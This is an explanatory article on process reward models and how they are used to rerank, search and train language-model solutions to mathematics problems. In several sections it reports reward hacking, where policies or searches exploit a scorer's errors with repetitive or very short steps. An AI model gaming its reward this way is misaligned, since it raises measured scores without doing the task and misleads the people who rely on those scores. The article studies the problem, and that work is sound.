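# Process reward models in search and in reinforcement learning

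## What is a process reward model, and what are its two uses?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution that a language model has written, usually with a number between 0 and 1. Most PRMs score solutions to mathematics problems, though researchers have also built them for computer code, web navigation and robotics. A simpler alternative, the outcome reward model (ORM), gives one score to the whole solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and many more human labels.

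The scores have two uses. In search, a language model writes many solutions or partial solutions, and the scores determine which ones to keep. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as a reward, and training changes the weights so that the model writes higher-scoring text. In both settings, the language model is called the policy.

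### One solution, two scorers

Lightman and colleagues print a model's attempt to find the average test score of a class of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The correct answer is 84. The model solves this problem 93.5% of the time, but this attempt went wrong. The table condenses the attempt to four steps. The numbers in the last column are invented for use in the discussion of labels below.

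| Step | Text | Correct? | Fresh completions, out of 8, that reach 84 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The scores add up to 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | That equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100. | No | 1 |
| 3 | 1,680 + 720 + 100 = 2,500. | Sum is right, but rests on step 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2,500 ÷ 30 = 83.33, so the average is 83.33. | Division is right, but rests on step 2 | 0 |

An ORM takes in the problem and all four steps and outputs the probability that the final answer is right. A good one would output something near 0, with no indication of where the trouble began. A PRM outputs four numbers, and a good one would give a high score to step 1 and a low score to step 2. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the two as

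$$p = \mathrm{ORM}(q, x), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t),$$

where $q$ is the problem, $x$ the solution and $x_t$ its step number $t$. The PRM's score for a step depends only on the problem and the text up to that point, so it can score a solution that nobody has finished yet. Search methods rely on this.

Most PRMs output a score directly. Others first write a critique of the step and then turn it into a score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these models generative.

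### What a step score means

Step 2 in the table is wrong, but a solver who continued from it might notice the mistake, go back and still reach 84. A scorer could therefore assess the work so far and predict whether step 2 is correct, or it could predict whether the final answer will be right if the solver continues from there. The second prediction is a value in the reinforcement learning sense, an estimate of future success.

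Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would keep the name PRM for models that score correctness and call the others value models. Most of the literature calls both PRMs, which causes confusion.

Correctness and value can disagree in either direction. Step 2 is wrong but still has some value if the policy sometimes recovers from it. Correct steps with almost no value are common on hard problems. Another example from Lightman and colleagues is simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which their model solves once in a thousand tries. A first line such as "this will need trigonometric identities" is correct, but its value for that model is only about 0.001. A stronger model continuing from the same line would be more likely to succeed, so the line's value, unlike its correctness, depends on which model continues.

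An ORM can also act as a value scorer. Uesato and colleagues train theirs to predict, after every step, whether the finished solution will match the reference answer. Its output partway through a solution is therefore an estimate of eventual success, much like a forward-looking PRM's.

### Where the labels come from

A scorer learns from labelled examples. These are easy to produce for an ORM, because researchers can sample solutions and label each one 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also gets a 1. Steps have no answer key, so researchers have labelled them in two main ways.

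One way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues' annotators saw a solution and the right final answer, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. For most of the data the task ended at the first negative step, so in the class-average example an annotator would mark steps 1 and 2 and stop. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution as well and asked only for the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake are labelled "correct", and the mistake and all later steps are labelled "incorrect". Under this scheme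 "correct" means that all the steps so far are correct, so steps 3 and 4 would still count as incorrect even though their arithmetic is sound.

The other way is to let a language model finish the solution from each step, several times over, and count how often it succeeds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took this idea from game-playing programs and used eight completions per step. They define two labels. If $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the answers of the $N$ completions and $a^*$ is the right answer, then

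$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

With the invented counts in the table, step 2 gets a soft label of 1/8 but a hard label of 1, the same hard label as the flawless step 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) still lists these two formulas as the common choices.

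Sampling needs no annotators, only problems with known answers, but it measures value. If the model with the one-in-a-thousand success rate labelled the sensible first line of the tangent problem, all eight completions would fail about 99% of the time (0.999 to the eighth power is 0.992), and the line would enter the training data as a bad step. Zhang and colleagues add a third source of labels, a strong language model that reads the solution and judges each step. They keep only the solutions on which the judge and the sampled completions agree about where the error is.

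Training a PRM is ordinary classification, whatever the source of the labels. The PRM outputs a number after each step, and training pushes that number towards the step's label.

### From step scores to one number

To compare whole solutions, a program needs an aggregation rule, which turns each solution's step scores into a single number. Suppose a scorer that judges each step on its own gives the four steps of the class-average solution scores of 0.98, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90.

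- The minimum is 0.10.
- The product is about 0.08.
- The last score is 0.90.
- The sum is 2.88.

The bad step lowers the minimum and the product but not the last score. The last score can still be the right choice, because the right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, which is how Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score. A value score instead estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. Values of 0.9 after step 1 and 0.9 after step 2 are two estimates of the same event, so multiplying them counts its uncertainty twice. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue for using the last score when the labels come from sampled completions, since the final estimate is based on the whole solution.

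The length of a solution also affects its score. If every step scores 0.95, a ten-step solution has a product of 0.60 and a four-step solution has a product of 0.81, so multiplying the step scores slightly favors short solutions. Adding them strongly favors long ones, with sums of 9.5 and 3.8. People seldom rank finished solutions by the sum, but reinforcement learning routinely adds up rewards.

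### Search with a fixed policy

Best-of-n, also called reranking, is the simplest use of a scorer. The policy independently generates n solutions to the same problem, the scorer rates each one, and the program outputs the one with the highest rating. In a common variant, weighted best-of-n, the program adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If one solution ends in 83.33 with a score of 0.8, and two end in 84 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, plain best-of-n returns 83.33 and the weighted version returns 84.

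Best-of-n spends as much computation on a solution that failed at its second line as on a promising one. Guided search uses step scores to stop early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, describe beam search with two settings, the number of candidates N and the branching factor M. With N = 16 and M = 4 it goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 versions of the first step.
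2. The PRM scores them, and the program keeps the best 4.
3. From each of those 4 the policy writes 4 versions of the next step, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. Scoring, pruning and extending repeat until the solutions end or the program reaches a limit, which Snell and colleagues set at 40 rounds.

Weighted best-of-n then picks among the remaining candidates. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) points out that best-of-n is beam search with a single round in which the "step" is a full solution. Snell and colleagues also describe lookahead search, in which the policy generates up to k further steps from each candidate, and the PRM's score at the end of those steps determines whether the candidate stays. Lookahead makes each decision better informed if the PRM is accurate, but it multiplies the compute by k + 1.

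Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, keeps a tree of partial solutions. In each round, the program moves down the tree from the problem statement, favouring steps with a high average score and adding a bonus for steps it has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it samples new steps from the policy and evaluates them, either with a PRM or by having the policy continue to an answer. It then updates the averages of every step on the path back to the start. The program can therefore return to a branch that looked poor at first, which beam search does not allow. Snell and colleagues regard lookahead search as a special case of this method without the randomness. They think exploration is mainly useful for learning a value function, which a finished PRM already supplies.

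All of these methods leave the policy unchanged for the next problem. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction between training, which updates a model's parameters, and test-time methods, which work on a fixed model.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also starts with the policy writing solutions and a scorer rating them, but it then uses the scores to change the policy. The program works out which parts of the text did better than expected and adjusts the weights to make those parts more likely and the others less likely. The changed policy then writes new solutions. A training run repeats this round many times, so the text scored late in training comes from a different policy than the text scored at the start.

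"Better than expected" has a precise meaning. The return at a given point is the total reward from that point on,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. The examples below take it to be 1. The value of a point is the return to expect there on average, and the advantage of what the policy wrote next is how much better it is than that average. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, boils the update down to a product of two factors: how good a piece of text turned out to be, and which change in the weights would make it more likely. With the advantage $A$ as the first factor, one update is

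$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w \mid c).$$

Moving the weights $\theta$ along the gradient on the right makes the policy $\pi_\theta$ more likely to write $w$ after the text $c$. The advantage determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The small constant $\eta$ keeps each move short.

An outcome reward comes only at the end, so every step of a solution has the same return (the sum of the rewards from that step onward). A PRM can supply a reward after each step. With the earlier scores (0.98, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90), the returns at the four steps are 2.88, 1.90, 1.80 and 0.90. Step rewards can help with credit assignment, which means deciding how much each step contributed to the result. The low reward at step 2 can indicate where the solution went wrong, while a single 0 at the end cannot. However, 1.80 of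 the 1.90 return at step 2 comes from later steps.

Two algorithms dominate this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and video games, trains a second network to predict the value and computes advantages from its predictions. It also limits the size of each update. If $\rho_t$ is the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, PPO maximises

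$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping and drops the value network, a model typically about as large as the policy. Instead the policy writes a group of G solutions to the same problem, and each solution's reward is measured against the rest of the group:

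$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If one of four solutions earns a reward of 1 and the others 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of the successful solution then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token of the others gets −0.58. If all solutions in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out.

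*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step rewards. This version normalises each step reward by subtracting the mean of all step rewards in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and every later step. If the normalised rewards of the four steps are 0.5, −1.5, 0.4 and 0.4, the advantages are −0.2, −0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, so training discourages step 2 and encourages step 3.

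Many set-ups add a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs has moved from another, and the penalty charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the common PPO recipe the program subtracts the charge from the reward at each token:

$$r_t = r_\varphi(q, o_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}.$$

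Here $r_\varphi$ is the scorer's reward, $o_t$ is the token and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is meant to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect scorer. GRPO adds the penalty to the training objective rather than to the reward. Some recent work with rule-based rewards omits the penalty; *Reasoning Curriculum* does so to encourage exploration.

Some reinforcement learning with a scorer departs from this pattern. Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, which combines the two uses. At each step, the policy proposes 96 candidates and the PRM picks the best. Ordinary supervised training on the resulting full solutions then teaches the policy to write similar ones.

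### Verifiable rewards and reward hacking

A rule or a program can supply the reward instead of a learned model, for example by comparing an answer with a known one or running tests on a piece of code. This is called a verifiable reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it for mathematics as 1 if the solution's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The rule doesn't check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the correct answer, 84, by luck earns 1. But a solution that ends in 83.33 earns 0 however its intermediate steps are phrased.

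A PRM learns from a limited set of solutions with imperfect labels, so it will score some texts higher than they deserve. This allows reward hacking, which is raising the measured reward without doing the task better. During training, a policy can happen to produce a phrase that the PRM overrates. The update makes high-scoring text more likely, so the policy then uses the phrase more often. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this in policies that train directly on PRM outputs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that PRMs make rewards gameable again at the level of steps, after verifiable rewards had removed this problem at the level of answers.

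Search can also favour a scorer's mistakes, because it selects for high scores too. The size of the problem in either procedure depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure selects for high scores and so how far it moves outputs from those of the original policy. Best-of-n can only choose among solutions that the original policy wrote, whereas training changes the policy itself and can move its outputs further away unless a penalty or early stopping limits the change.

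PRMs have often helped with reranking, but using them as rewards in training has led to reward hacking. Does a PRM that is good for reranking have to be good for training too?

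## How much do process reward models help reranking and search?

The best-known evidence that PRMs help reranking comes from Lightman and colleagues (2023). They sampled 1,860 solutions from a fine-tuned GPT-4 for each of 500 problems in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics, and used a scorer to choose one solution per problem. Their PRM, trained on the human step labels in PRM800K, chose a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for majority vote, which takes the most common final answer without a scorer. The PRM led at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number rose.

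The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so these figures alone don't prove that step labels are better. The ORM's training set had 100 random solutions per problem and was more than ten times as large as PRM800K. For PRM800K, the team favoured wrong-answer solutions that their best PRM at the time rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. To remove these differences, they trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to supply the labels. Step labels beat whole-solution labels at every size of training set. The team also estimated that labelling convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones.

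The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. With 100 samples per question, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority vote. The PRM beat majority vote on every exam, with its largest lead on the AMC, an American mathematics competition (53.2% against 32.8%). The ORM did worse than majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams in the set (68.9% against 80.0% in calculus, for example).

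### When can a scorer beat a vote?

A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) helps to explain that gap. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer with probability $p_1$ and some wrong answer with probability $p_k$. If the right answer is the most common one, the chance that a vote over $N$ samples fails shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. If the wrong answer is more common, the vote converges on it instead:

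$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \le e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p_1})^2}.$$

If the right answer turns up in 20% of samples and one wrong answer turns up in 40%, a vote over 100 samples is right at most 3% of the time, and even less often with more samples.

A scorer can help most on problems where the right answer is present but outnumbered. Such problems must have made up at least a fifth of the AMC questions, since the PRM found the right answer on that many more questions than the vote did. A scorer can also do harm when the right answer is already the most common one, because plain best-of-n fails whenever a single wrong solution gets the highest score.

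The margin has been much smaller with a newer policy and only a few samples. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and a PRM from the same family on 23 sets of problems, with eight solutions per problem. Choosing the solution whose last step had the highest PRM score gave an average accuracy of 72.7%, against 71.4% for majority vote. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the PRM was more accurate than majority vote on only 15 of the 23 sets, less accurate on five and equal on three. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so a perfect chooser would have improved on majority vote by 8.4 points, compared with the PRM's 1.3.

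A poor choice of aggregation rule can more than cancel the gain from a PRM. Taking the minimum, product or average of the step scores did about as well as using the last score. The sum gave 67.6% and the maximum 68.8%, both below the vote.

| Comparison | Samples per problem | Majority vote | Best-of-n with a PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lightman and colleagues, MATH | 1,860 | 69.6% | 78.2% |
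| Lightman and colleagues, AMC | 100 | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| Cinquin and colleagues, average of 23 sets | 8 | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Cinquin and colleagues, olympiad problems | 8 | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Cinquin and colleagues, MATH | 8 | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| Cinquin and colleagues, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 8 | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Cinquin and colleagues, Minerva Math | 8 | 41.5% | 39.3% |

These comparisons give both methods the same number of samples, which slightly favours the PRM. A PRM has to read every solution, and if it is as large as the policy, reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Reading takes less time, because the PRM can process all the tokens at once. With equal compute, voting could therefore use up to twice as many samples. That would hardly matter at 1,860 samples, where most votes have settled, but at eight samples it could shrink or erase a 1.3-point lead.

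A PRM also needs to suit the policy whose solutions it scores. When Snell and colleagues trained one on PRM800K and used it on solutions by Google's PaLM 2, even best-of-n easily exploited its errors. They suspect that the GPT-4 solutions in the data were too different from PaLM 2's, so they switched to labeling their own model's steps by sampling completions from each one, as in *Math-Shepherd*. Cinquin and colleagues also found that their PRM's scores tracked correctness better on MATH and GSM8K, the sources of its training problems, than on other datasets.

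### One round of beam search

The class-average problem from earlier has 20 scores of 80, 8 of 90 and 2 of 100. In this example, a beam search keeps two partial solutions and generates three next steps for each. Beam A starts with the total, written as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. Beam B starts with the observation that 8 students scored 10 points above 80 and 2 scored 20 points above it. The PRM scores in the table are invented.

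| Candidate | Next step | Correct? | PRM score | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | The total is 1,600 + 720 + 200 = 2,520. | Yes | 0.91 | Yes |
| A2 | The total is 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100. | No | 0.35 | No |
| A3 | The total is 1,600 + 720 + 100 = 2,420. | No | 0.89 | No |
| B1 | The extra points come to 8 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 120. | Yes | 0.88 | No |
| B2 | The extra points average 15, so the class average is 95. | No | 0.40 | No |
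| B3 | The extra points come to 8 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 140. | No | 0.93 | Yes |

The program keeps A1 and B3, deletes the other four, and has the policy write three continuations of each survivor. Because the PRM scored B3 too high, the search has lost the correct B1, and half of the next round's continuations will build on a wrong total. The search can still reach 84 through A1. If the PRM had scored A3 at 0.92 instead of 0.89, both survivors would have been wrong, and the search could have recovered only if the policy later corrected the mistake.

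If none of the six candidates were pruned and all arithmetic from here on were correct, two would reach 84 and the other four would each reach a different wrong answer. A majority vote would then return 84 without a scorer.

### Which method wins at which budget?

Snell and colleagues compared best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search on the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used. They allowed each method up to 256 generations per problem, where one generation is one sampled solution or one beam. With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets beam search often did worse than best-of-n. Lookahead search generally did worst at a given budget.

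Results vary widely between problems, which the averages don't show. The team drew 2,048 solutions per problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the policy's success rate.

- On the two easiest groups, the accuracy of beam search fell as its budget rose from 4 to 256. Best-of-n showed no such decline.
- On the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n.
- On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

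Their explanation is that the PRM already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so selecting more aggressively for high scores mainly favors solutions with whatever irrelevant features the PRM has learned to reward. On harder problems, the policy rarely writes a correct solution on its own, and step scores can guide it towards one.

Some of the outputs support this reading. The search sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and sometimes produced solutions of only one or two steps. These scored well without solving the problem better, which is reward hacking even though the policy's weights never changed. The poor results of lookahead search also fit this explanation, since it optimises the PRM's scores most strongly, although the extra compute used by its simulated steps also puts it at a disadvantage.

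Choosing the method based on a problem's difficulty did about as well as best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 generations instead of 64. This comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem even when the estimate used PRM scores instead of known answers.

### Why wider and deeper search favours errors

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* derives a limit on useful search from a simple model. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One candidate is right, the other $n-1$ are wrong, and the right one is better by $\Delta$. The right candidate gets a single draw of noise. The best-scoring wrong candidate has the luckiest of $n-1$ draws, which lifts its expected score by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. Once this bonus exceeds $\Delta$, adding candidates is expected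 to hurt. The largest useful number of candidates is therefore

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If right steps score 0.3 higher than wrong ones and the noise is 0.15, the limit is about 8 candidates. Reducing the noise to 0.10 raises the limit to about 91, so a modest improvement in the scorer can justify a much wider search. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, because in practice several candidates are often right and beam search keeps more than the top one.

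The accompanying experiments used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions in ten subjects. With a PRM supplying the scores, beam search with width 4 and 16 candidates per round raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% for Mistral, from 59.2% to 65.4% for Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% for Qwen. When the score was the model's own confidence in its text, the same search lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and left Qwen's unchanged. These changes are relative to a single sample, not to a vote or best-of-n with the same compute. The experiments also stopped at width 4 to limit compute, below the width at which the formula predicts that the accuracy of PRM-guided search would start to decline.

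The problem gets worse as the search gets longer. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse a search that keeps only the top-scoring partial solution after each step. In their model, the search fails permanently once it picks a partial solution that can't lead to the right answer, so the risk of failure accumulates with each step. A 3% risk per step becomes a 46% risk over 20 steps. Keeping k candidates is safer, because the search then fails only if at least k wrong candidates outscore every right one in the same step. A weak policy makes failure more likely because it generates fewer right candidates and more wrong ones that might score highly by chance.

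Accurate scores alone don't make a narrow beam safe in beam search. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs an artificial case in which the scores come from an exact value function, yet beam search discards every path that begins with the better first step unless its width exceeds $2^{H/2-1}$, where $H$ is the length of the solution. For a solution of length 20, the width must exceed 512.

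### Stronger policies and long reasoning

Search with a PRM can make a small model competitive with much larger ones. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, the 500 test problems mentioned above. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a harder competition. The search method had to suit the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problems.

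A scorer adds less to a stronger policy, at least on a fixed set of problems. In the beam-search experiments of *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, the weakest of the three models gained 8.9 points and the strongest gained 3.4. Majority vote with Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 87.0% of MATH, and the PRM adds 1.2 points, whereas Lightman and colleagues' PRM added 8.6 points to a majority-vote score of 69.6%. These two results also differ in the scorer and the number of samples, so policy strength explains only part of the contrast.

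PRMs are also harder to use with models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long reasoning in which they try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A search that prunes every incorrect step would discard solutions that the model was about to correct, so a scorer that estimates eventual success suits these models better than one that judges correctness. Their reasoning also doesn't divide neatly into steps. One method listed in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring blocks of a fixed length. A PRM can still be useful with long reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model that beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. However, comparing it with larger models doesn't show how much of the gain a plain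 majority vote would have achieved.

*KARL* (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching through documents and that reinforcement learning had already improved. The team trained a value model on the agent's own attempts and used it to guide a tree search with two branches at each point. They ran several such searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with short factual answers, and combined the results. A vote weighted by the value model's scores beat a plain majority vote, so the scores carried information beyond how often an answer appeared. The weighted vote also beat choosing the single highest-scoring attempt. Lightman and colleagues had found no noticeable benefit from weighting the vote this way, perhaps because their PRM was accurate enough to pick good answers without a vote.

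### How much accuracy has search lost?

Search has its own form of reward hacking, and the measured harm depends heavily on the comparison. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, beam search averaged 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, against 72.7% for best-of-8. Neither difference is statistically significant, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and tree search about 11 times as many. Tree search had the best result on six of the 23 sets, more than any other method, but scored 31.7% against 74.0% on one set of multiple-choice science questions. The worst method was a greedy search that always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree. It averaged 46.0%, largely because almost half of its runs never reached an answer.

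The PRM's scores were less reliable at earlier steps, where search depends on them most. Their correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n that ranks solutions by their last score avoids the less reliable early ones.

Joo and Klabjan compared PRM-guided beam search with best-of-n in 16 settings, using two small policies, four benchmarks and budgets of 16 and 64. Beam search did better than best-of-n in five settings, worse in nine and the same in two. Its largest loss was 7.8 points on AIME 2024, or seven of 90 attempts. Four of its five wins came with the same policy at the larger budget, so a larger budget doesn't always favour best-of-n.

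They recovered much of the loss without retraining anything. Similar partial solutions tend to share the same scoring errors, so their method gives up some score for variety. It chooses which candidates to keep by maximising

$$s^\top q - B\sqrt{q^\top K q},$$

where $s$ holds the PRM scores, $q$ marks the chosen candidates with ones, $K$ records how similar each pair is, and $B$ reflects how far the scores might be off. Two near-identical candidates incur a penalty of $2B$, while two unrelated ones incur only about $1.4B$. At a budget of 16, this rule raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 72.4% to 76.8%, above the 75.2% of best-of-n, and added less than 1% to the running time.

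*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports the largest losses. It compares PRM-guided beam search with independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions, measuring coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. With one solution each, search was ahead, by more than 20 points in one comparison. With 32, it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH. On the second-hardest level of MATH, it trailed by 44 points, and by 46 when the training data excluded that level. Search fell behind despite using more compute, since it considered eight candidates for every path it kept.

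Yu and colleagues investigated why search failed when guided by a value model trained only on final answers. They continued partial solutions many times and recorded which ones could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the policy had written at least one such partial solution, but the value model had ranked all of them too low to be kept.

Coverage overstates what a user loses by using beam search instead of best-of-n. Beam search concentrates on a few similar paths, so its 32 solutions vary less than 32 independent ones, but a user needs only one right answer that the program can identify. Measured losses in the accuracy of the chosen answer have ranged from a fraction of a point to about 8 points.

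## What happens when step scores are added up as a training reward?

Three early projects trained policies with step scores, and all reported gains over their starting models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) then added step scores to an ordinary reward for right answers. Their model's accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% within one pass through the training problems.

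### Early gains

Uesato and colleagues began with a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the worked solutions in GSM8K. Expert iteration with their PRM raised its accuracy on the GSM8K test from 58.9% to 65.6%. The PRM wasn't essential to this gain. Using an ORM to select whole solutions gave 68.8%, and training on solutions with the right final answer, without any scorer, gave 65.0%.

This method picks the best candidate for each step separately and never adds scores together, so a longer solution gets no extra credit. It also stops after 15 steps.

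*Math-Shepherd* used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, with a PRM score as the reward at the end of each step. It compared this with PPO that used one ORM score at the end of the solution.

| Policy | Test | Before | PPO with an ORM | PPO with a PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
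| Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

The PRM gave the larger gain in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But it was less useful for reranking the trained policy's solutions. Before training, choosing among 256 Mistral solutions per MATH-500 problem by PRM score gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, PRM selection gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. The team suspected that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

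*DeepSeekMath* reports that GRPO with a learned reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The paper doesn't specify whether that run used outcome or process supervision. It compares the two on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, where process supervision did better on both tests, but it shows these results only as curves. In its later report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts.

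Neither *Math-Shepherd* nor *DeepSeekMath* compared step scores with a plain check of the final answer within the same algorithm. Their results suggest that a PRM can be a better reward than an ORM, but do not show whether either is better than a plain check.

Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) reported mixed early results in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*. They reduced each solution's step scores to a single number and gave it to the policy as a reward at the end. Using the highest step score produced their best GSM8K result, a relative improvement of 33%, but lowered accuracy on MATH. Using the average or the minimum lowered accuracy on both. The experiment showed that the aggregation rule matters in training as well as in reranking, but it is weak evidence about larger models because the policy had only 1.3 billion parameters and the PRM 300 million.

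### Adding step scores to a success reward

Gao and colleagues call a reward for the right final answer a success reward, and they asked whether a learned scorer could add anything to it. They trained policies to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + \mathrm{Correct}(q, s) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)}\right].$$

Here $s$ is a solution with $K$ steps to the problem $q$, and $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step $k$. $\mathrm{Correct}(q, s)$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the step scores, and the last term is the KL penalty. In the runs, a right answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, the same ratio as $\alpha = 0.2$. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), also defines the objective for step-level rewards as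 a sum over steps.

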